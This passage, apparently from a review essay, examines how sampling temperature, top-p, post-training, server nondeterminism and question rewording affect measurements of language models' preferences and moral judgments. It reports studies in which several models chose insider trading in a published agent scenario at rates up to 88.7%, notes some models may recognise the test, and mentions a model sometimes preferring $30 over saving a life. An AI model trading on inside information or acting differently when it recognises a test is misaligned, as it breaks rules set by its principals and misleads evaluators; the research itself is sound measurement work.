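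*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes this effect in a study that simulated shoppers' choices. At temperatures below 1, the dominant option, Pampers at 31 cents, was chosen even more often than it should have been. The paper attributes this to temperature acting from the first token onward, which changes the text that leads up to the choice.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how much temperature can change a decision with moral stakes. They gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent has an opportunity for insider trading, and read the decision from the model's whole next turn. They ran each model 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of trials at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. The rate for Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7%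 to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of trials, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke them.

DeepSeek's curve can't come from a simple choice between two tokens, because under the log-odds rule a rate that starts near 0 rises towards 50% with temperature without ever falling. A safety tester who ran this scenario only at T = 0 would have concluded that DeepSeek rarely trades on inside information.

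### Is 1 the natural setting?

Keeling and Street use this dependence to argue against reading a model's confidence from its repeated answers. If a model has degrees of confidence, they must be encoded in its weights. But the same weights give a different spread at every temperature, which the user picks, so the spread reflects both the model and the user's choice. The objection applies equally to preferences.

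Some argue that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be less arbitrary than the others. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with real text and adjusts the weights to correct the errors. The probabilities at T = 1 are therefore the model's estimates of which token comes next, and any other temperature distorts them.

Keeling and Street also recommend setting top-p, another common sampling setting, to 1, so that it drops no tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold p, then draws only from those. If the threshold is 0.5, a 60/40 choice becomes 100/0, because the first token passes the threshold alone. If it is 0.9, both of those tokens stay in the draw, but a 95/5 choice loses its less likely answer. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead, and keeping only one gives the same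 result as T = 0. A researcher who reports the temperature but leaves top-p at 0.9 may never see a rare answer, however many samples she draws.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which tested how well models reproduce the survey answers of demographic groups, states that no temperature is clearly right. At low temperatures, the answers to several questions were concentrated on very few options, and at high temperatures, more of the answers were invalid. These results are a reason to tune the temperature when the goal is to imitate people, but they don't affect the argument from training, which concerns what the probabilities mean for the model itself.

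Even with both settings at 1, Keeling and Street's earlier objection about the missing mechanism still stands.

### What post-training does to the spread

The case for T = 1 applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Chat assistants also go through post-training, in which developers train the model towards the kinds of answers they want. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others. After that, a probability of 0.70 is no longer an estimate of how often real text continues in a certain way.

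If post-training simply multiplied every logit by five, the new model at T = 1 would answer exactly as the old one did at T = 0.2, so a 60/40 split would become 88/12. The model would still favour the same options in the same order, but its answers would look far more decided. Thurstone's formula has the same problem, because a split determines only the ratio of the gap to the noise.

Real post-training is less uniform, but it has a similar setting built into it. Developers commonly reward good answers while penalising the model for moving far from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

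new log-odds = old log-odds + (reward for the first option − reward for the second)/β

If a model's answers split 60/40 and the reward is higher for the first option by 0.1, the split becomes 80/20 with β = 0.1 and 92/8 with β = 0.05. The preference in the reward is equally mild in both cases. The splits differ because of β, which engineers may choose for reasons unrelated to how strongly anyone holds the preference.

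Several studies have found that spread falls during post-training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities of the first token of each reply, which depend only on the prompt. The entropy of these probabilities, a measure of their spread, fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and whole replies also became more alike. Most of the drop in entropy came from highly rewarded samples.

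*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this narrowing follows from the usual goal of maximising the average reward, even when several answers are equally valid. An answer the model already gives often is also rewarded often, so training can reinforce it further. A slight initial lead could then grow until the model gives that answer almost every time, even though no one judged it to be better.

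Raising the temperature after training does not restore the variety that training removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Verine and colleagues that reached this conclusion. A high temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsensical ones, and not just those that lead to the sensible answers training suppressed. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, the answers that the model Phi-3 gave in the role of different people varied too little even at high temperatures.

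Answers about values narrow in the same way. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) drew ten long answers to each question at T = 0.9 and inferred from each answer which values the model put first. The rankings generally agreed more closely after alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The training may have given the models a firmer ranking of values or made them more likely to repeat one familiar line of argument. Comparing the spread before and after training can't distinguish between these explanations unless the researcher also varies the situation.

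### Why studies of temperature seem to disagree

Some studies report that temperature greatly changes a model's consistency, and others that it has little effect. They can all be right because they measure different things.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a standard 30-question questionnaire about morality, with a rating from 0 to 5 for each question. Each model answered every question ten times in every role. They calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each combination of character and question, averaged these, and defined moral robustness as 1 divided by the average. As the temperature approaches 0, the standard deviation does too, so robustness rises without limit. In principle, any model can have any robustness score at the right temperature.

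At T = 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness score of about 108, and the lowest-scoring models had scores of about 3.3. Such a low temperature greatly magnifies the differences between models. Suppose one model splits 60/40 between ratings of 3 and 4 at T = 1, and another splits 70/30. Their robustness scores at T = 1 are almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.2, but at T = 0.1 they are 7.7 and 69. The 33-fold gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the lowest-scoring models therefore doesn't mean that its moral views are 33 times firmer.

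The ranking of the models by robustness is more reliable. Costa and colleagues used the token probabilities of five OpenAI models to calculate their robustness at different temperatures, and the ranking stayed the same throughout the range they studied. They also found that a model's family, such as Claude or Llama, accounts for about 96% of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale, while size makes no clear difference. They conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training. This is plausible, but post-training narrows the spread of answers, so the more robust models may not hold firmer views.

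An older study, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), seems to reach the opposite result. It claims that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and does not depend on temperature. For each of 500 moral questions, the researchers scored how similar in meaning a model's answers were. When they asked the same question five times, consistency fell as the temperature rose. When they asked five paraphrases of the question, consistency hardly changed, and they based their claim on this second result.

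Suppose a model favours metaphors 60% of the time with one wording of a prompt and 40% of the time with another, and the researcher uses each wording equally often. The total variance of the answers is the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the two wordings' averages.

At T = 1 the variance within each wording is 0.24 and the variance between them is 0.01, for a total of 0.25. At T = 0 the model always picks metaphors with the first wording and the list with the second, so the variance within each wording falls to 0 and the variance between them rises to 0.25. The total is unchanged, but lowering the temperature has turned random disagreement into systematic disagreement. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the meanings of written answers instead of counting votes, but the same trade-off could explain their flat result. Their data did show that temperature strongly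 affects one kind of consistency.

The 48-point shift that Libert and colleagues found is in a third quantity, the average rate of one decision. This rate can change even if the variance stays the same. For example, a model that breaks the rules 30% of the time has the same variance, 0.21, as one that breaks them 70% of the time.

Studies that compare models with people often find that sampling settings have little effect. One reason is that a model may lack the variety of opinions found among people, and drawing from its probabilities differently won't supply it. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed the average agreement between models and matched people, from 0.542 to 0.540. The models' variance rose slightly but stayed far below that of the people.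 *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) likewise found no significant change in simulated preferences after lowering either temperature or top-p to 0.2.

### Noise from the server

Answers often vary even at a temperature of 0, which should at least make them repeatable. At T = 0, DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 300 trials, a rate of 5.3%. If it had given the same reply every time, the rate would have been 0% or 100%.

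This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions, and the resulting small differences in its logits can change which token it picks when two have nearly equal logits.

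The order of the calculations changes mostly because of other people's traffic. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that models give varying results because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides up the sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

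Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, doesn't solve this. The rounding differences arise before the draw, in the probabilities themselves, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on Thinking Machines Lab's work to add such a mode. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the greater precision of 32-bit arithmetic also largely removes the problem, whereas spreading a model over four graphics processors instead of two generally made it worse.

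Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities directly. They ran four open-weight models on ten test questions, each time alongside 1 to 15 other questions, and compared the token probabilities across repeated runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Softmax produces this difference. If the gap between two logits changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.1 points.

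Server noise therefore most affects evenly balanced preferences, which are also the hardest to measure. Jee and Shaw saw this at T = 0, where answers varied mostly for pairs of films with similar strengths. Lowering the temperature can magnify the noise, because dividing the logits by a smaller number also enlarges their error. If two answers are tied, a shift of 0.1 in the difference between their logits produces a split of about 52/48 at T = 1 and 73/27 at T = 0.1.

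Libert and colleagues repeated their batches of 300 trials six times and found that the rates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points from run to run, at low temperatures as well as high ones. For a rate near 30%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of six runs, so it can explain most of this variation at ordinary temperatures, but at T = 0 the rates should not have varied at all. The 48-point effect of temperature on DeepSeek is far larger than both the variation expected from chance and the variation seen at T = 0.

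A commenter who re-ran part of *Utility Engineering* reported much bigger swings after asking GPT-4o mini whether it would prefer that one person be saved from a terminal illness or that it receive $30. The model sometimes favoured the money by about 60/40 and sometimes saving the person by about 90/10. The probabilities themselves had changed, and each split lasted for several requests in a row. The project's first author saw no such switching and got the life-saving answer more than 95% of the time. He had requested one answer at a time, while the commenter had also requested several at once. He suggested that this difference might be the cause.

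Nobody established the cause. A drop from 60% to 10% for the money requires the gap between the logits to change by about 2.6, which seems too much for rounding errors alone. The requests may have reached different versions of the model, or copies running on different hardware.

Such switching would undermine the assumption that 20 samples are independent draws from one distribution. If the researcher sends all 20 requests within a minute, the answers may all come from the same temporary state of the server, which would make her confidence interval too narrow. She can guard against this by spreading the requests over several days and comparing the batches. If the interface reports token probabilities, she can also check whether they stay the same, but not every company provides them. Costa and colleagues could use them for only some of their models, and OpenAI's interface listed only the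 20 most likely tokens.

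## Repeating a question compared with rewording it

The researcher drew her 20 samples with one fixed prompt, so they can't show how the model would have answered a slightly different version of the question. Sampling stability is agreement between answers to exactly the same prompt. Perturbation stability is agreement between answers when the wording, option order or format changes but the meaning does not. A model can have sampling stability without perturbation stability.

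To measure test-retest reliability, psychologists give people the same questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. To measure parallel-forms reliability, they compare scores on two versions that ask the same things in different words. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies both ideas to language models, cites test-retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-established personality questionnaire. It also explains that poor reliability limits what a test can predict. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.40, its scores can't correlate with any outcome at more than √0.40, or about 0.63, because noise weakens the observed correlation.

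*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that a retest is easier for a model to pass than for a person, since only random sampling, rounding differences and unannounced updates can change the model's answers. In an extreme case from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model graded 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. This produced a perfect reliability of 1.000, but a bad grader that repeated its scores would get the same result. Rewording the grading instructions gave a more informative figure, although three wordings were too few to make it precise.

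### Variance within and between wordings

Suppose the researcher asks her question in yes-or-no form, using two wordings. The model answers "yes" 95% of the time to "Would you rather write metaphors than alphabetize a list?" and 5% of the time to "Is writing metaphors something you would choose over alphabetizing a list?" If she uses each wording equally often, half of the answers are "yes", and their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

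As in the earlier example of two wordings at different temperatures, this total is the variance within wordings plus the variance between them. If p is the probability of "yes" with one particular wording, and p̄ is the average of p over all the wordings, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − p̄)²

Here the variance within each wording is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the variance between wordings is 0.45² = 0.2025. Rewording therefore accounts for 81% of the total variance.

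If the researcher used only the first wording, 20 samples would include at least 18 "yes" answers about 92% of the time, and she would conclude that the model firmly prefers metaphors. If she used only the second, she would be just as likely to conclude that it firmly prefers the list. Drawing 1,000 samples would make either conclusion look more certain.

A model that splits its answers 50/50 under each wording also has a total variance of 0.25, but all of it is within wordings. The pooled answers of the two models look the same, so the researcher has to record which wording produced each answer.

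If a researcher draws only a few samples per wording, chance can look like an effect of the wording. With five answers per wording, a model that has a 50% chance of saying "yes" under every wording might say "yes" four times to one and once to another. The expected variance in its share of "yes" between wordings would be 0.25/5 = 0.05 from chance alone. The researcher has to subtract this from the observed variance before attributing the rest to the wording.

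### Certain but inconsistent

An early attempt to separate the two kinds of variation came from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the total probability of all the replies in which a model chooses action a in scenario x:

P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), for every reply s that means a

The action entropy measures how uncertain this choice is when the question has one fixed form:

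H(x) = −Σ P(a | x) log₂ P(a | x)

For two actions, it is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly. The marginal action likelihood then averages over different forms of the question. If z(x) is the scenario in form z, and P(z) is the weight given to that form,

P(a | all forms) = Σ P(z) P(a | z(x))

Finally, question-form consistency compares the choices under each form with this average, P̄:

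QF-C = 1 − average over forms of KL(P(z) choices ‖ P̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A consistency of 1 therefore means that the form of the question does not change the distribution of answers.

With equal weights, the entropy of the pooled choices equals the average entropy within each form plus 1 − QF-C. This splits uncertainty much as the formula for variance does. The table applies these measures to three imaginary models that each answer two wordings.

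| Share of "yes" with each wording | Pooled "yes" | Average entropy within wordings | Consistency (QF-C) | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The first two models have the same pooled entropy for opposite reasons. Scherrer and colleagues found the same contrast among real models.

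One survey gave 28 models hypothetical moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. The other 680 are ambiguous, as when someone must decide whether to help their terminally ill mother, who wants to end her life. The researchers presented each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. At temperature 1, they drew five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones.

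Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios. Three small OpenAI models answered confidently under each form but changed their answers when the template or the order changed, as in the first row of the table. Small models from Google and BigScience were unsure under every form, which is closer to the second row.

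Seven models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, showed clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, splitting their answers about 80/20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. If so, the preferences at least carried over to scenarios that the models had probably not seen in training.

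The researchers gave all six forms equal weight, but they acknowledge that different weights can lead to different conclusions. If the researcher with the metaphors used her first wording three-quarters of the time, she would get "yes" in about 73% of answers, close to her original 14 out of 20 (70%). The pooled figure depends on her choice of wordings, as the spread does on her choice of temperature.

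### Values across wordings, formats and languages

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested a wider range of changes. They used GPT-4 to help write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, then compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For multiple-choice questions, they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so random sampling did not affect these results.

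Large models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent on all four measures, and at least as consistent as 165 people who answered some of the same questions. The models were clearly less consistent on more controversial topics. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency, Llama 3 scored about 0 for related questions on women's rights and about 0.4 for those on euthanasia. The people's consistency varied in a similar way.

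Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were generally more consistent than chat models across related questions. This doesn't necessarily mean they had firmer values, because a model that gave every option the same probability on every question would also be perfectly consistent on this measure.

Later work on newer models has been less reassuring. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, and once with each of 30 system prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they then calculated

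noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that one model's answers varied more than the average answers of different models did. Adding the two spreads together overstates the noise somewhat, because independent sources of variation partly cancel out. Still, a change of tone alone could move a model about as far as two countries are from each other on a standard map of cultural values.

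The most striking case was Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable. Of the 29 alternative prompts, 25 produced a different rating from the first prompt. This could mean that the ratings were scattered, or only that the first prompt produced an unusual one. The standard deviation was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale, too small for the model to have been choosing randomly between approval and condemnation. The study doesn't show how stable the rating was when the same prompt was repeated, because the researchers queried this model in a way that recorded no variation between repeats.

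A well-meant rewording can also make a question worse. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to avoid a refusal by one model. That wording gave the question a median noise ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten. Restoring the survey's wording lowered it to 0.95.

### Repetition and rewording side by side

The clearest direct comparison comes from questions with right answers. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models about 400 questions from two factual tests and one mathematics test. They wrote seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, pairs of answers to different wordings were split, with one right and one wrong, more often than pairs of answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA,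 a test of common misconceptions, 6.6% of same-wording pairs and 17.2% of different-wording pairs were split. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

If p is the probability of a yes, two independent yes-or-no answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. Halving the disagreement rate for repeated questions therefore gives a variance within wordings of 0.033. If the seven wordings are a fair sample of the possible ones, the total variance is 0.086, and about 62% of it comes from differences between wordings.

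With those figures, 20 answers to one wording would give an estimate of the average over all wordings with a standard error of about 0.23. Even unlimited answers to that wording would leave the error at about 0.23, because the same wording would affect them all. One answer to each of 20 wordings would reduce the error to about 0.07. The researcher could therefore have learned much more from her 20 samples by rewording the question each time, although she would need some repeats to tell the two kinds of variance apart.

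For values as for facts, repeating one prompt can greatly understate how much a model's answers vary. Variation under rewording is harder to interpret for values, though. A model that answers a factual question correctly with five wordings and wrongly with two probably has the fact stored, and the two wordings failed to bring it out. Instability under rewording is therefore weak evidence that nothing is stored. The same may be true of a preference, but there is no answer key to show which wording brought out the real one.

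*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared repeating a question with rewording it on moral questions. Ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rated the possible actions in 20 dilemmas, always in fresh conversations and at temperature 1. The 24 forms of the rating question differed in their scale, wording and direction, and in which of two actions they asked about. In the median configuration, the form of the question accounted for 90.2% of the variance across forms and repetition for 9.8%. In 40% of the cases where Huang repeated a question, the model gave the same rating every time.

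Repetition made the ratings look more precise than they were, but this does not show that the models had no stable moral views, because the 90% is a share of a small total. On a scale from −1 to 1, where the ends represent full support for one action or the other, the spread between forms was only 0.10 to 0.21, while the dilemmas spread over 1.35 to 1.98 of the scale's two units. Each model therefore put the dilemmas in much the same order however Huang asked for the ratings.

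Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended the comparison to six languages. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about up to 105 short stories in which somebody does something more or less wrong. They separated the effects of repetition, option order and the choice of evaluative word. When models answered a plain question in their own words, three repeats of the same prompt led to different judgments only 2.5% of the time. Swapping the evaluative word, such as asking whether the act was "right" instead of "wrong", shifted the judgment by at least half the scale in 8% of cases with the plain question and in 27% when models had to choose between two lettered statements. Reversing the order of the statements had a separate but smaller average effect, with models picking the second one about 55% of the time.

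These figures count different things, so the gap between 2.5% and 8% is only a rough guide. Checking whether repetition and rewording identify the same stories as unstable is a better test of whether one can replace the other. Huang, Lu and Cai found that stories whose answers varied more under repetition also produced more disagreement between formats, but the correlation was only 0.25. The variation in a model's answers under repetition is therefore a weak predictor of how much a new format would change them.

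Translation changes every word of a question, but the models' judgments stayed largely the same. A model's judgments of the stories in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. Both figures are high partly because every model condemns the worst acts. After the researchers removed what the models had in common, a model's answers in one language most closely matched its own answers in another in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. This is some of the best evidence that models have lasting and individual patterns of moral judgment, though a model can have such a pattern across stories without every judgment being firm.

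Rewording a question sometimes changes a model's answers no more than repeating it does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Surface edits changed the models' verdicts 7.5% of the time, while repeating identical prompts changed them 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Without the repeats, the researchers might have attributed the 7.5% to the edits.

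Repetition alone can also produce a lot of disagreement. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji went with a tweet. Over half of the tweets got inconsistent answers across five identical runs, even at a temperature of 0.2, while answers to mathematical problems stayed stable. This shows that answers to a single wording can vary a lot when several are about equally good, though emoji choice is weak evidence about values. The relative effects of wording and repetition can also differ between two measures of the same replies. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, it attributes only 4% to the prompt and 34% to sampling.

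### How a slight push can reverse an answer

A shift from 95% to 5% looks like a change of mind, but a very small effect of wording can cause it. Huang describes the choice between two actions with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance according to its ratings, from −1 to 1, and m is how far the wording shifts that stance, positive for one wording and negative for the other. The parameter s determines how abruptly the choice switches from one action to the other as the stance changes. Across the models, estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

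Suppose a model is indifferent between two options, so θ is 0, and one wording pushes it toward the first option by 0.09 while another pushes it toward the second by the same amount. If s is 0.03, the model picks the first option 95% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other, compared with 52% and 48% if s is 0.95. The push is the same in both cases, but the lower s turns a small lean into a near-certain answer. If θ were 0.5 and s were still 0.03, the model would pick the first option almost 100% of the time under both wordings, and the push would make no visible difference.

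In Huang's results, paired wordings mostly agreed on dilemmas where a model's ratings clearly favoured one action, and disagreed where the ratings were nearly tied. So if two wordings reverse the answer, the model may have only a weak preference between metaphors and lists, even if it gives the same answer all twenty times to each wording.

The answer words themselves can push a model towards one answer. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually answered "no" to both. Repeating either question would have produced a very consistent answer. The pull towards "no" disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", which suggests that it came from the word rather than from a neutral view of the action, which could also lead someone to answer "no" to both.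 *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had found a similar leaning in older models. In its English questions, the negative answer was between 31% and 203% more common when the options were "yes" and "no" than when they had the neutral labels A and B.

When models could state their decision in their own words, these problems mostly went away. They chose one of the two actions in 97.5% of replies, and their stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. A model's "yes" can therefore be unstable even when its judgment is fairly stable.

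Huang, Lu and Cai found that the first word of a reply can conflict with the judgment in the rest of it. Asked "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a model may begin with "Yes" and then explain that it does not agree. They compared the opening word, read by a fixed rule, with the judgment in the full sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Yet the judgments in the full sentences after negative questions closely matched those the models gave elsewhere, with a median correlation of 0.94. A researcher who counted only opening words would have reported a large effect of wording on moral judgment, when wording mostly affected the use of "yes".

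### When new words ask a new question

Comparisons like these assume that rewording a question doesn't change its meaning. If it does, a model with firm preferences should change its answer. Moore and colleagues read all their English paraphrases to check for this and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. In one pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether doing so is the government's responsibility. Somebody could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

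The objection is stronger for some of the larger effects. In Huang's ratings, the biggest source of variation between forms, at about 45%, was whether the question asked if an action was acceptable, right or something one should do. These differ in meaning, since an action can be acceptable without being what one should do. Changing the numerical scale, which clearly doesn't affect the meaning, accounted for only 2% to 3%. Some of the apparent instability in these models may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to language.

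The retold Reddit stories raise the same problem. A reader may reasonably draw different conclusions about the narrator's honesty or remorse from a confession than from an outsider's account of the same events. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* suggests that models use the point of view as a cue to the social situation. This would explain why the models' judgments in 38% of the disputes stayed the same after surface edits but not after a change of narrator.

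One remedy is to check that the rewordings mean the same thing as the original. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if other language models judged it equivalent to the original, and human readers agreed with that judgment in 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. This check is easier for questions about facts than for questions about values, because two factual questions with different correct answers can't be the same question.

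Researchers can also give the same versions of a question to people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this for questionnaires on sexism and morality, on the grounds that subtle differences in meaning would make people's answers less consistent too. A model then counts as unstable only if its answers vary more than people's do. The models in the study by Moore and colleagues passed a comparison like this, even though it probably favoured the people, who saw all the paraphrases of a question and could remember what they had just answered.

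A researcher can also make changes to a prompt that should not matter under any reading. In the insider-trading scenario used by Libert and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B never broke the rules with certain company names, but did so in as many as 88.7% of trials with other versions of the prompt. All nine types of edit they tried had a significant effect on the model's behavior. Qwen3 235B's rate of rule-breaking varied by up to 48.7 percentage points. It is hard to see how a company's name could make insider trading more acceptable, so the objection can't explain these results.

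Several other models never broke the rules in any version. They may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or they may recognise a well-known published test and refuse regardless of the details. Libert and colleagues point out that their edits can't distinguish between these explanations, because every version keeps the structure of the original scenario.

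## Whether pairwise choices add up to one set of values

A model may firmly prefer metaphors to lists and lists to limericks, but also firmly prefer limericks to metaphors. It might give the same answers however often the questions are repeated or reworded, yet no ranking of the three tasks would fit them all. Answers to different but related questions are coherent to the extent that they fit one ranking or utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, higher for better options). Coherence is stronger evidence of a lasting ranking than getting the same answer repeatedly. When a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, the model can't make its answers fit by looking back at earlier ones.

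### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The best-known test of this kind is in *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders.

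Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers tested only some of them. Their software began with random pairs, then favoured pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and called each outcome's average value its utility. They then checked whether the utilities predicted the preferred option in pairs left out of the fit.

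The predictions became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were circular, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini also stayed closely correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long programming task. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

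The choice of outcomes probably helped keep the cycle rate low. Almost any reader would rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak and a kayak above the asteroid, so triples like this are unlikely to produce a cycle. Choices among Jee and Shaw's films, which are harder to rank, produced more cycles.

The cycle rate also depends on how sharply a model's probabilities favour one answer. Take a model that chooses A over B and B over C 70% of the time each. If the log-odds add up along the ranking, it chooses A over C about 84% of the time. One answer to each of the three questions will then form a cycle with probability

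0.7 × 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.84 ≈ 0.15

At a temperature of 0.2, the same model would choose A over B and B over C nearly 99% of the time, and the probability of a cycle would fall to about 0.0004. The ranking of the options and the relative gaps between them would stay the same. Post-training can sharpen a model's probabilities in a similar way, so a lower cycle rate in larger models need not mean that their values are better ordered.

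Sharp answers alone don't remove cycles, though. A model with a firm but arbitrary favourite in every pair would still form cycles in 25% of triples. The low rate of cycles therefore rules out large models answering each of these questions arbitrarily, but it doesn't measure how strongly they favour one outcome over another.

Mazeika and colleagues also used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They gave the model one outcome at a time and used a probe to predict that outcome's utility. In larger models, these predicted utilities explained the pairwise choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

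This is evidence against the view that a model works out its preference only when it sees two options side by side, because the probe used only a single outcome. But a probe detects any information that correlates with its target. It might pick up how pleasant most people would find an event, which the model has to represent anyway to write about people. To show that the models use a utility of their own, an experimenter would have to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the choices change too.

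### More decisive or more complete

The researchers measured each model's preference confidence, meaning how strongly its pooled answers favour one outcome in a pair. Larger models had higher preference confidence, which the researchers interpret as "a form of emerging completeness".

In decision theory, a person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally has complete preferences over the two. Preferences are incomplete when a person neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal. This may be true of the university that can't say how much good teaching makes up for weaker research.

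A model that moves from a 60/40 split to a 95/5 split has become more decisive, but its preferences may have been complete all along. A 50/50 split could come from indifference or from a gap in the model's preferences. Confidence alone can't separate these cases, and changes in temperature and post-training can both raise it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive answers could still be random arrangements. They answer that worry by measuring cycle rates, but those rates don't show that a less decisive model has less complete preferences.

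### Thirty dollars or a life

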